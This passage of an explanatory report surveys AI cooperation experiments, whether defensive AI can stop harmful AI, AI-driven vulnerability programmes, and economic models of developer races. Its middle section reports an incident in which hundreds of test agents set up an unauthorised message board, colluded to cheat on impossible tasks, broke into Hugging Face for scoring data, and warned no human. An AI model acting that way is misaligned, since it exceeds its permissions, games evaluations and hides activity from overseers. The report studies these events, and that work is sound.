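A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to, following a plan that everybody can read. It might cooperate if every player has asked it to play for them, and defect otherwise. A contract changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must give 2 points to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator then earns only 1 point, so both do better by cooperating. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

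Selection favoured cooperation under these arrangements, the opposite of what happened in Willis and colleagues' large groups. But the games were much smaller, and nobody could break a contract or bribe a mediator. Contracts also let some models profit from others. Before users switched models, the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning scored 114%, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 56% and was sometimes too generous.

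Reputation worked much less well than the simple algebra in the previous section suggests. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, as a conditional cooperator should. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Giving them more information about past partners made matters worse. An honest agent would gain little from a good reputation among agents like these.

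Repeated dealings and enforceable agreements therefore have the best experimental support, at least in groups of two or three. They sustained cooperation among agents told to be selfish, so they don't depend on altruists, but the experiments don't show that altruists would last. Assortment has much weaker support, because the altruists in these experiments met each other only by chance. Huynh and colleagues cite a closer test by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), in which agents' instructions became selfish when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

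## Whether a well-meaning AI can stop a harmful one of equal ability

The agents in the last section's games could hurt each other only by keeping points for themselves. An agent that wants to break into a bank or release a virus is a harder problem, because refusing to trade with it isn't enough and someone has to stop it. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) sums up the usual hope in an invented online argument, in which a caricature of Yann LeCun says his good AI will take down the other side's rogue AI.

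### Why equal ability need not mean a balance

Suppose one copy of a model tries to break into a hotel chain's booking system while another copy tries to keep it out. The defender has the harder job even though the two are equally capable. If the system has a hundred weak points and the defender closes 99 of them, the attacker may still get in through the last one, and it can choose when to try.

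The guard has advantages too. It works for the owner, so it can change the code and lock accounts, and it doesn't have to hide. It may have started work months before the intruder. If most people are honest, guards should also have far more total computing power than intruders, like the aligned majority in Christiano's example.

But a harmful agent may be willing to cause damage that a well-meaning one won't. If an intruder gets into a hospital's network, the agent guarding it might be able to stop the intruder by shutting down every computer, but it hesitates because patients could die. The intruder can threaten to shut down the computers itself, and Christiano said a well-meaning side can't copy that kind of threat.

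### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Scholars of war often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border gives little protection, because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France left its Maginot Line incomplete before the Second World War, partly to save money, and Germany took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

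Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in software. They consider flaws that a program's developers don't know about, which an attacker can use until somebody fixes them. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender separately finds and fixes *D*. On average, the number of flaws that the attacker knows about and can still use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

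The table shows what happens when there are ten flaws and both sides find the same number of them. The last column uses a modified version of their model, in which the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker can use, if the defender fixes all it finds | Attacker can use, if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
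| 10 | 0 | 5 |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two rarely find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because it has fixed nearly everything the attacker could find. But if the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker benefits throughout.

These averages understate the attacker's chances if a single flaw is enough to get in. When each side finds nine flaws out of ten, the attacker has a 90% chance of knowing the one that the defender missed. The attacker has the same chance of knowing an unfixed flaw when each side finds only one. If a defender with more resources finds and fixes nine while the attacker finds two, the attacker's chance falls to 20%.

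Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, although real programs change constantly, and that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. If similar AIs tend to find the same flaws, that helps the defender, who will already have fixed much of what the attacker discovers. SiliconANGLE (2026) provides slight evidence of such overlap, reporting that OpenAI's coding agent flagged patterns matching four of six flaws that developers later confirmed and fixed in dnsmasq, a networking program. One program is too little to show how common this is.

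### Patches and vaccines

The defender wins in the end only if it can cover every weak point and covering a point makes it safe. Software can come close to meeting both conditions. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, attackers can't use it against the new version, and millions of computers can download the fix overnight, though many owners put off installing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions, and they leave pathogens to future work.

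Defending against pathogens looks much harder. A vaccine rarely protects everyone who receives it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Vaccines also take a long time to develop and approve. Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every week would reach about a million cases in 20 weeks.

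An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it, while an attacker could release a virus without any safety testing. A well-meaning AI of equal ability would therefore probably respond too late unless people had prepared in advance, for instance by cleaning indoor air, as Buterin's defensive programme proposes. Cleaner air works even against a new virus.

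Tabarrok is less worried, because new technologies have seldom changed the balance between offense and defense. He relies partly on a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, which seems right, since they also depend on how often people choose to attack. Nuclear missiles are extremely hard to stop, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation. That fear wouldn't restrain an agent that didn't mind being destroyed.

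### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. The partners in this effort, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash for open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. The Cloud Security Alliance says the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

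Repairs have been much slower. By Anthropic's count, as of 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, or about 6% (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). In the example with ten flaws, if both sides found all ten and the defender fixed 6%, the attacker could still use 9.4 on average.

Developers had patched a somewhat larger share of the most serious flaws. longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that they had patched 75 of the 530 it had reported, or 14%. Some of the projects' maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were also receiving a flood of poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

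After five months, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 confirmed fixes, or 0.8% of everything Glasswing had found. That implies about 26,000 findings, of which fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. At that rate, reporting the rest would take almost four more years. But many of those may be trivial or false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic.

The counts also seem to leave out what partners fix in their own products. The news site devtake says that one version of Firefox in April included fixes for 271 flaws Mythos had found, almost three times as many as Anthropic listed for all 281 projects in May. If that's right, an organisation with plenty of paid engineers can fix its flaws quickly, and small projects are the bottleneck.

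The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there is something "fishy" about how few of the flaws have been patched, and he complains that Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If it isn't better, keeping it from attackers protects people less than Anthropic suggests.

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. Part of it, Patch the Planet, tries to avoid swamping maintainers. A human security engineer checks every finding before a maintainer sees it, and engineers help to write the patches. In the first week, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects. SiliconANGLE reports hundreds of issues and dozens of completed patches, while Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* mentions hundreds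 of bugs plus 51 "issues", 19 of which developers had already fixed. Nineteen out of 51 is a far higher share than Glasswing's, but Trail of Bits had to assign its whole research staff to the work.

OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months. It will prioritise groups including water companies, electricity grids, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. That should help the defenders with the least money, but the dollar figure doesn't measure how many security gaps anyone will close.

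### The months before open models catch up

A restricted model gives defenders a head start only until attackers get an equally good one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, less than the six months Scott Alexander assumed.

Glasswing began in April, so if open models caught up on schedule, in four months, attackers could have had something like Mythos by August. About a month after that, VulnCheck counted 0.8% of the findings as fixed. The comparison is rough. Open models could be further behind in hacking than in other skills, and anyone who downloads a large model also needs the computers to run it. But a criminal might steal a closed model, or trick one into helping, before the four months were up.

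In late August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter calling for defenders to get better tools, funding and training. The letter warned that "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (quoted in Gans, 2026, *It's worse*). Better tools for finding flaws won't be enough to do that in time, since according to Anthropic the limit is now how fast people can check, report and patch the flaws AI finds.

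### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack into practice targets. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report.

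Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, so they worked together on ways to cheat. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. About 700 agents took part, and they reached private data. They were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI wasn't running one.

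No agent ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large batch of agents, including the main organisers, stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It could do this however clever the intruders were, because it owned the system.

About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Many of the agents that didn't join had probably stopped running by then.

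METR does describe a few agents that held back:

- One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed away.
- Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on using its stolen access.
- When an agent asked the others whether it could email a real person to request data, one of them vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack anyway.

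None of the agents warned a human. METR's search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job. Others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority, and one posted an urgent call for containment there after it found a secret key. METR describes no agent that tried to stop the attack as a whole.

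In the earlier example based on Drexler's argument, a plot among twenty AIs failed because each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If 700 agents had each had even a 1% independent chance of reporting the attack, the probability that none of them would report it would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the chance was much lower or the agents didn't decide independently. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so they may well have made the same decision hundreds of times.

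Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and METR saw little sign of free-riding. In a sample of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, though METR didn't check these labels closely. Hendrycks had warned that AIs might evolve altruism that left people out. These agents' altruism also left people out, though they had not evolved in a market.

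This was not a fair test of a well-meaning guard. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had turned off filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had asked them to watch each other, and they had no obvious way to report a problem. METR's figures also leave out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. There was too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading. They couldn't rule out that it had missed things or misled them.

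Even so, the incident is strong evidence against relying on bystanders to intervene. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but nearly all carried on. An AI meant to protect people from other AIs probably needs to be given that job from the start, to have some independence from the AIs it watches, and to have a person it can contact.

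A defending AI must also be allowed to do the job. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, the models' safeguards interfered, so it used a Chinese model instead. Those safeguards were designed to stop such attackers, but the attackers had been running without some of their usual safeguards.

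The economist Joshua Gans had argued against slowing AI down until there was evidence of harm. After reading METR's report, he wrote that the evidence had arrived and that there were no good options. He noted that the industry's letter proposed almost everything except a slowdown, although OpenAI had already paused some training.

### Who sells the defence

Bomey and Sabin found that executives and researchers still consider more AI the surest solution to harmful AI. One executive compared writing rules for a powerful model to keeping a teenager in at night. Parents can forbid leaving by the doors, garage or windows, but they won't think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. Another AI might think of more possibilities than the people writing the rules, and could also react faster. But security teams already have more products to choose from than they can assess,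 and an analyst pointed out that running guard agents alongside working agents would take extra computing power. Nvidia, which has announced a free platform for monitoring agents, sells the chips that provide this power.

Mint is harsher, arguing that AI companies release models that make attacks faster and cheaper, then offer protection that only they can supply. Customers who build their security around one company's products may find it hard to leave, and small businesses and public bodies may not be able to afford protection. Mint still welcomes the defensive programmes, but argues that people shouldn't rely on protection from the companies that made it necessary.

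Some of the danger existed before the companies did. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's models found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 23 years. A defence sold for profit can also work well, just as Adam Smith's baker makes good bread to earn a living. But protection is harder for customers to judge than bread, because they may not find out whether it works until somebody attacks.

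Mint asks whether developers should be liable when their agents find a flaw and an attacker exploits it before anyone can patch it. A developer that might owe $10 million for an unpatched flaw would gladly pay a maintainer $10,000 to fix it, which would help with the backlog Glasswing has built up. But if developers were liable only for flaws their own agents had found, the cheapest way to avoid paying would be to stop looking for flaws. Making them liable for attacks their models carry out would be safer, because they couldn't avoid that liability by not checking other people's software.

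## Why rivalry between developers might lower or raise safety

A developer that had to pay for the damage from its AI models' attacks would spend more on preventing them. But developers also compete with each other, and one that spends an extra month on testing may fall behind a rival. In some formal models of this pressure, competition leads to disaster, while in others it gives developers a reason to be careful.

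### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the winner. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

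Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*, so winning is worth at most that much to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake if

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader can afford a safety level of *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

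For example, let *D* be 0.2 and *e* be 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could get just under 0.4 by winning, but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 by letting the leader win. The rival would therefore overtake, so the leader has to choose a lower safety level to stay ahead. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.3 to the rival, so it gains nothing by overtaking and the leader doesn't need to go lower.

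| Enmity | Leader's safety, if it is ahead by 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The rival loses in every row, but how much it minds losing determines how careful the winner can be. The formula holds only if the rival acts sensibly. A rival that dropped all its precautions, even though it would regret winning that way, could force the leader's safety down to 0.2, however strong or weak the enmity.

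### More rivals and more information

To compare larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*. A team gains at most one point by dropping its precautions, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than recklessness.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one race in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, teams choose full safety (*s* = 1) if there are two of them and *s* = 0.4 if there are five.

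The table gives the overall risk of disaster for the same values, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race here is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. If enmity between teams is low, though, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

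Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. They recognise that keeping capabilities secret could hinder this, because secrecy makes it harder for teams to agree.

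A reader of *ai arms race*, a LessWrong page about the paper, objected that a team's AI may need some safety to work in the real world at all. If so, not every precaution should lower the score. A booking agent that often pays the wrong hotel is both unsafe and a bad product, so fixing it would help its developer win. The model fits better where a precaution only delays a product that customers would have liked without it.

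### Races that last longer

Real developers also make more than one decision. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, designed by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always earns a company more in that round, but it adds to the company's risk of losing everything it has earned, including any prize.

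In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in this kind of race responded to what their opponent had just done and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. In the race between two teams, the pressure also comes from the losing side. A reckless company in Domingos and Han's game loses only its own earnings, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, whereas a real catastrophe would also harm other developers and the public.

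In 2020, Han and colleagues published an evolutionary model of a race between developers. Developers who ignored safety won if the prize could be reached soon. But each developer's interests conflicted with what was best for everyone only under some conditions, so Han and colleagues warned that regulating every race might not help.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what all three have at stake. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

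If the developers race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all follow the limit that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as an illustration, not an estimate.

In this model, developers go too fast partly because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, but the prize for arriving first matters more. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce it by 0.083. Without the prize, a developer that bore the whole danger would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because it is not very impatient. A developer that bears a third of the danger would need three times that reduction, 0.0075. This is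 still less than a tenth of what the delay would achieve, so only the prize can explain why developers don't wait.

But Gan chose the strength of the prize to make developers race at this speed. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract them for this to happen, but we can't use it to predict whether it will. When the full race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of prize fits the assumed behaviour.

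Spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less in the model. If every developer devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Gan doesn't expect the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it covers audits, not the speed of development.

The race could end, however, if every developer published all its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Gan calculates that they would all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Scott Alexander feared that Dr. Amoral would use Dr. Good's published work to finish first, but in Gan's model all developers share a single frontier. Gan accepts that real developers publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read whatever they published.

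Research on secrecy is similarly divided. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong's model, however, the race is safer when teams know less about capabilities. Both could be right. In a single race with no agreement, a team that can't see its rivals' progress has less reason to take risks. But if developers have agreed to slow down, each needs to check that the others are doing so.

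### What customers, insurers and courts can pay for

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always make AI less safe, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the result. Each gives developers a return on what they spend on safety.

Suppose a hospital would lose £1 million if an agent deleted its appointments. If this happens once in a hundred years with a careless developer's agent and once in a thousand with a careful developer's, the hospital should pay up to £9,000 a year more for the careful one. But after three years without an accident, the hospital would still have almost no evidence of whether its agent's developer was careful, because even a careless developer's agent had a 97% chance of causing none.

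An insurer that covered 10,000 hospitals with each agent could tell which agent was safer, because it would expect about 100 claims a year from one group and ten from the other. It could then charge the second group less, so the careful developer would gain customers even if no hospital understood why its agent was safer. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and they have none for a disaster that has never happened. They also couldn't pay out after a disaster that destroyed the economy.

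Customers may also want things that harm them or other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which spread addictive content even though the companies using them faced healthy competition. The same limit of selection by customers came up in Boudry and Friederich's comparison of developers with dog breeders.

Courts can make developers pay for harm to strangers. Suppose £2 million of testing would cut the chance of a £100 million accident from 5% to 1%. A developer that had to pay the full £100 million would save £4 million on average by testing, so it would run the tests. A developer that owned only £30 million could lose no more than that, so testing would save it only £1.2 million on average and it would skip the tests. Any developer could likewise ignore the worst accidents, since none could pay for those. Developers might therefore have to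 carry insurance or set money aside in advance.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that financial incentives still favour speed. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn that back. Some customers may switch to open-weights models, which can be cheaper to run and are considered safer by some people. The threat of losing customers could therefore lead a developer to raise or lower safety, depending on whether customers are leaving for a safer product or a cheaper one.

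### Rivals as critics, and the danger of having none

A rival can also improve safety by finding faults in a developer's models. It has engineers who know where to look, and it may win customers by publishing what they find. Enmity, which made Armstrong's race dangerous, would help here because a hostile rival would look harder. But a developer has less reason to publicise a fault that its own models share, since the news could scare customers away from both companies. Outsiders also can't easily inspect an AI that a developer uses only internally.

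In Armstrong's model, a developer with no rivals would take every precaution, because cutting them would gain it nothing. However, the model gives a team a payoff of 1 whenever its AI works, regardless of what the team does with it. Hibbard's fear that somebody would be tempted to abuse the power of a single AI applies to its owner too. Customers would have nowhere else to go, so the owner could charge what it liked and ignore complaints. It could also use the AI to take control of a government. And it might be wrong about which precautions were enough, with no competitor to show that another method worked better.

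Suppose a race between developers carries a 20% risk of disaster, having a single developer would cut this to 5%, and abuse of power by that developer would be as bad as a disaster. The single developer is then better only if its chance of abusing its power is below about 16%. People who trust governments or companies to different degrees could disagree about whether the chance is that low, even if they agreed about everything else.

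Gan's common limit would partly avoid this choice, because it restricts speed without reducing the number of developers. They could still compete for customers and look for each other's faults. But some body would have to enforce the limit, and it would have some of the power a single developer would have had.

### Whether competition wears down scruples

So far, we have assumed that developers take precautions only because doing so is profitable. Some owners and managers would also give up profit to avoid hurting people, and economists disagree about whether competition makes them less willing to do so.

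Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can destroy ethical conduct even if nobody becomes greedier. He treats ethical conduct as something people buy less of when they become poorer. Suppose the owner of a shoe factory earns £50,000 a year and would give up £10,000 of it to avoid employing children. If his rivals employ children, their costs fall, and so does the price of shoes. His income might then drop to £8,000, and he could no longer give up £10,000.

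Misconduct spreads when it lowers a firm's costs. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its taxes can undercut honest firms, and neither the firm nor the official wants to report the bribe. But if an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm was entitled to anyway, the bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. Skipping a safety test is more like the tax bribe, because the developer saves money and its customers may not mind.

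Shleifer also considers young technology companies that exaggerated their earnings during a stock-market bubble. They needed investors' money to stay in business, and honest accounts might have put investors off. A developer that has to raise billions every year could be under similar pressure to exaggerate how capable or safe its AI is.

Shleifer thinks moral appeals work best on firms with profit to spare. Campaigners can persuade Nike not to employ children because its brand earns it extra profit, but its subcontractors may have none to spare. He also doubts that government regulation can do much when the conduct it forbids lowers costs, especially where enforcement is weak.

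He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes countries richer, and people pay more for ethical conduct as they get richer. Bartling, Valero and Weber found some support for this in a laboratory market, where higher incomes caused consumers to make more socially responsible purchases. This process is too slow to help with a race that might last 18 months.

### When competition makes no difference

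*The morality of markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2024) finds that, in many markets, a firm behaves just as ethically under intense competition as under weak competition, even if its customers prefer it to behave badly.

Suppose a safety check costs a developer £2 per customer and slows the product down, which annoys each customer as much as a £3 price rise. The check prevents £20 of harm to strangers per customer, which the developer values at £6 if it gives other people a weight of *w* = 0.3. It can cut its price by £3 to keep the same customers, pay £2 for the check and still consider itself £1 better off per customer. That £1 doesn't depend on how many customers it has, so the check is worthwhile to the developer however many its rivals have taken.

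More competition does make customers quicker to leave a firm that annoys them. But it also lowers prices, so the firm has less profit to lose on each one. Dewatripont and Tirole show that these effects cancel exactly under three conditions:

- The firm cares about harm in proportion to how much it sells.
- It can change its price freely.
- The cost of behaving well is also proportional to sales.

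AI developers may not meet the condition about prices. A developer can't easily lower the price of a free chatbot, and a discount won't make up for losing the reward for being first. When prices are fixed, competition raises standards if customers want careful products. It lowers them if customers prefer careless ones, because developers then have no other way to attract them.

The condition about costs is doubtful too, because much safety work costs the same however many people use the product. Suppose a test costs £10 million, prevents £20 of harm per customer, and doesn't bother customers. With *w* = 0.3, a developer values the test at £6 per customer. If two developers share five million customers equally, each values the test at £15 million and runs it, but if five developers do, each values it at £6 million and skips it. Some developers might solve this by sharing the tests.

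Dewatripont and Tirole also find conditions in which firms imitate each other's standards. If prices are fixed and customers prefer careless products, taking customers from a careful rival does more harm than taking them from a careless one. A leader with high standards therefore gives other ethical firms a reason to raise theirs. Low standards spread in the same way. Dewatripont and Tirole say Purdue Pharma, which marketed the painkiller OxyContin deceptively, had a strong "contamination effect" on the rest of its industry.

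### When the most ethical firms suffer

Firms also have to avoid losing money. In the £2 safety check example, a rival that cares nothing for strangers skips the check and gains an advantage of £5 per customer, £2 from lower costs and £3 from convenience. If the rival earns £8 per customer, the careful developer can match its offer and still earn £3. But if competition cuts the rival's profit to £4, the careful developer would lose £1 per customer by matching it. It would have to make fewer checks, find a donor or leave the market.

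In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, if customers prefer careless products, every firm's conduct approaches that of the least ethical firm as competition intensifies. Even in a market made up only of non-profits, the arrival of one profit-seeking firm is enough to lower the non-profits' standards. As evidence, Dewatripont and Tirole cite Arnould and colleagues (2005), who found that more competition from profit-seeking hospitals led non-profit ones to base managers' pay and replacement more on financial results.

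*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) emphasizes this danger more. It argues that markets pass on people's moral values imperfectly, so firms do too little good even when some of them are very ethical, and that competition then drives the very ethical firms out. Dewatripont and Tirole had already accepted that the most ethical firms might need protection. The main dispute is how often firms can adjust their prices and still make a profit.

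Scruples survive competition better when they belong to a firm's staff and investors than when they belong to its owner. If engineers accept lower pay to work for a careful developer, and this saves the developer £5 per customer, its cost disadvantage disappears and competition can't drive out its high standards. This could matter for AI because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it only works if the researchers can tell which developers are careful.

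For that reason, Dewatripont and Tirole recommend making firms' conduct more visible rather than weakening competition. They also suggest protecting very ethical suppliers from the strongest competition and considering legal forms that let managers pursue goals other than profit.

Experiments give some support to Dewatripont and Tirole's claim that competition need not erode ethics. In laboratory markets set up by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), sellers chose a price and whether to make a cheap version of their good that harmed somebody outside the market or a more expensive one that didn't. According to Dewatripont and Tirole, stronger competition did not reduce people's concern for those outsiders. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, a page in a replication database, records one successful repeat, from 2019, which also found that people behaved much the same whether the harm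 was concentrated or spread out.

These results are encouraging, but the sellers could set their own prices, which is one of the conditions needed for competition to make no difference. The sellers also knew exactly what harm each version caused. There was no prize for finishing first, so the experiments provide little evidence about the pressures in Armstrong's or Gan's race.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

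Careful developers often give this reason for joining a race they consider dangerous. Dewatripont and Tirole mention arms sellers who give the same reason for selling to dictators, and farmers who say that if they didn't cage their animals, shoppers would buy cheaper imported meat from animals kept in worse conditions.

An experiment by Falk and colleagues (2020) shows how tempting the excuse is. People could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse that would otherwise be killed. In another version, the mouse could be saved only if all eight people in a group gave up the money, and many more people took the money. If each of the other seven had a 50% chance of giving up the money, your sacrifice would make a difference less than 1% of the time. Dewatripont and Tirole also cite a 2023 experiment by Bartling and Özdemir, in which people relied less on the excuse when a strong social norm opposed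 the act.

Whether the excuse is valid depends on what would happen if the developer refused. Suppose a developer has 100 customers, and its product causes £20 per customer of harm to strangers, or £2,000 in total. If it withdrew the product, 80 customers would go to a competitor and 20 would do without.

| Harm per customer from the competitor's product | Harm after the developer withdraws | Effect of withdrawing |
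|---|---|---|
| £20 | £1,600 | £400 less harm |
| £25 | £2,000 | none |
| £30 | £2,400 | £400 more harm |

The excuse is fully valid only in the last two rows, where somebody else would do at least as much damage. In the first row it is mostly true, but the developer is still responsible for a fifth of the harm. If the competitor needed another six months to release an equally dangerous model, refusing would also give defenders that time to prepare, even if it prevented nothing afterward.

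The excuse that somebody else would build the AI anyway is weaker for a developer deciding whether to enter a race, because its entry would change how the others behave. In Armstrong's race with *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and every team's capability known, the average risk of disaster is 42% with two teams and 53% with three, because the third team makes the others less careful. The third team could make up for this only by being unusually safe, which would make it less likely to win, or by persuading the others to slow down.

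For developers that are already racing, Gan's model partly supports the excuse. If one of them adopts the pace that is best for all three, the other two also slow down, but not all the way to that pace. The risk falls, but by much less than if all three had to follow the same limit, and the developer that slows down first may lose its lead.

Several developers might all prefer that everybody stop, even though each could honestly say that the others would carry on without it. That excuse would not justify opposing a limit on every developer, because the limit would bind the others too. A developer that uses the excuse but opposes such a limit needs another reason, such as doubting that anybody could enforce it or fearing what the enforcers would do with their power.

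## What developers did under competition in 2025 and 2026

Armstrong's race model predicts that developers will cut their precautions when rivals are close, while Dewatripont and Tirole think many firms would keep their standards however much competition they faced. The leading AI developers have since provided some evidence for both views. They made some safety promises conditional on what competitors did. They also paused training, delayed models and let outsiders inspect their work. But several of these steps came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, so competition may have had little to do with them.

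### Promises with exceptions for rivals

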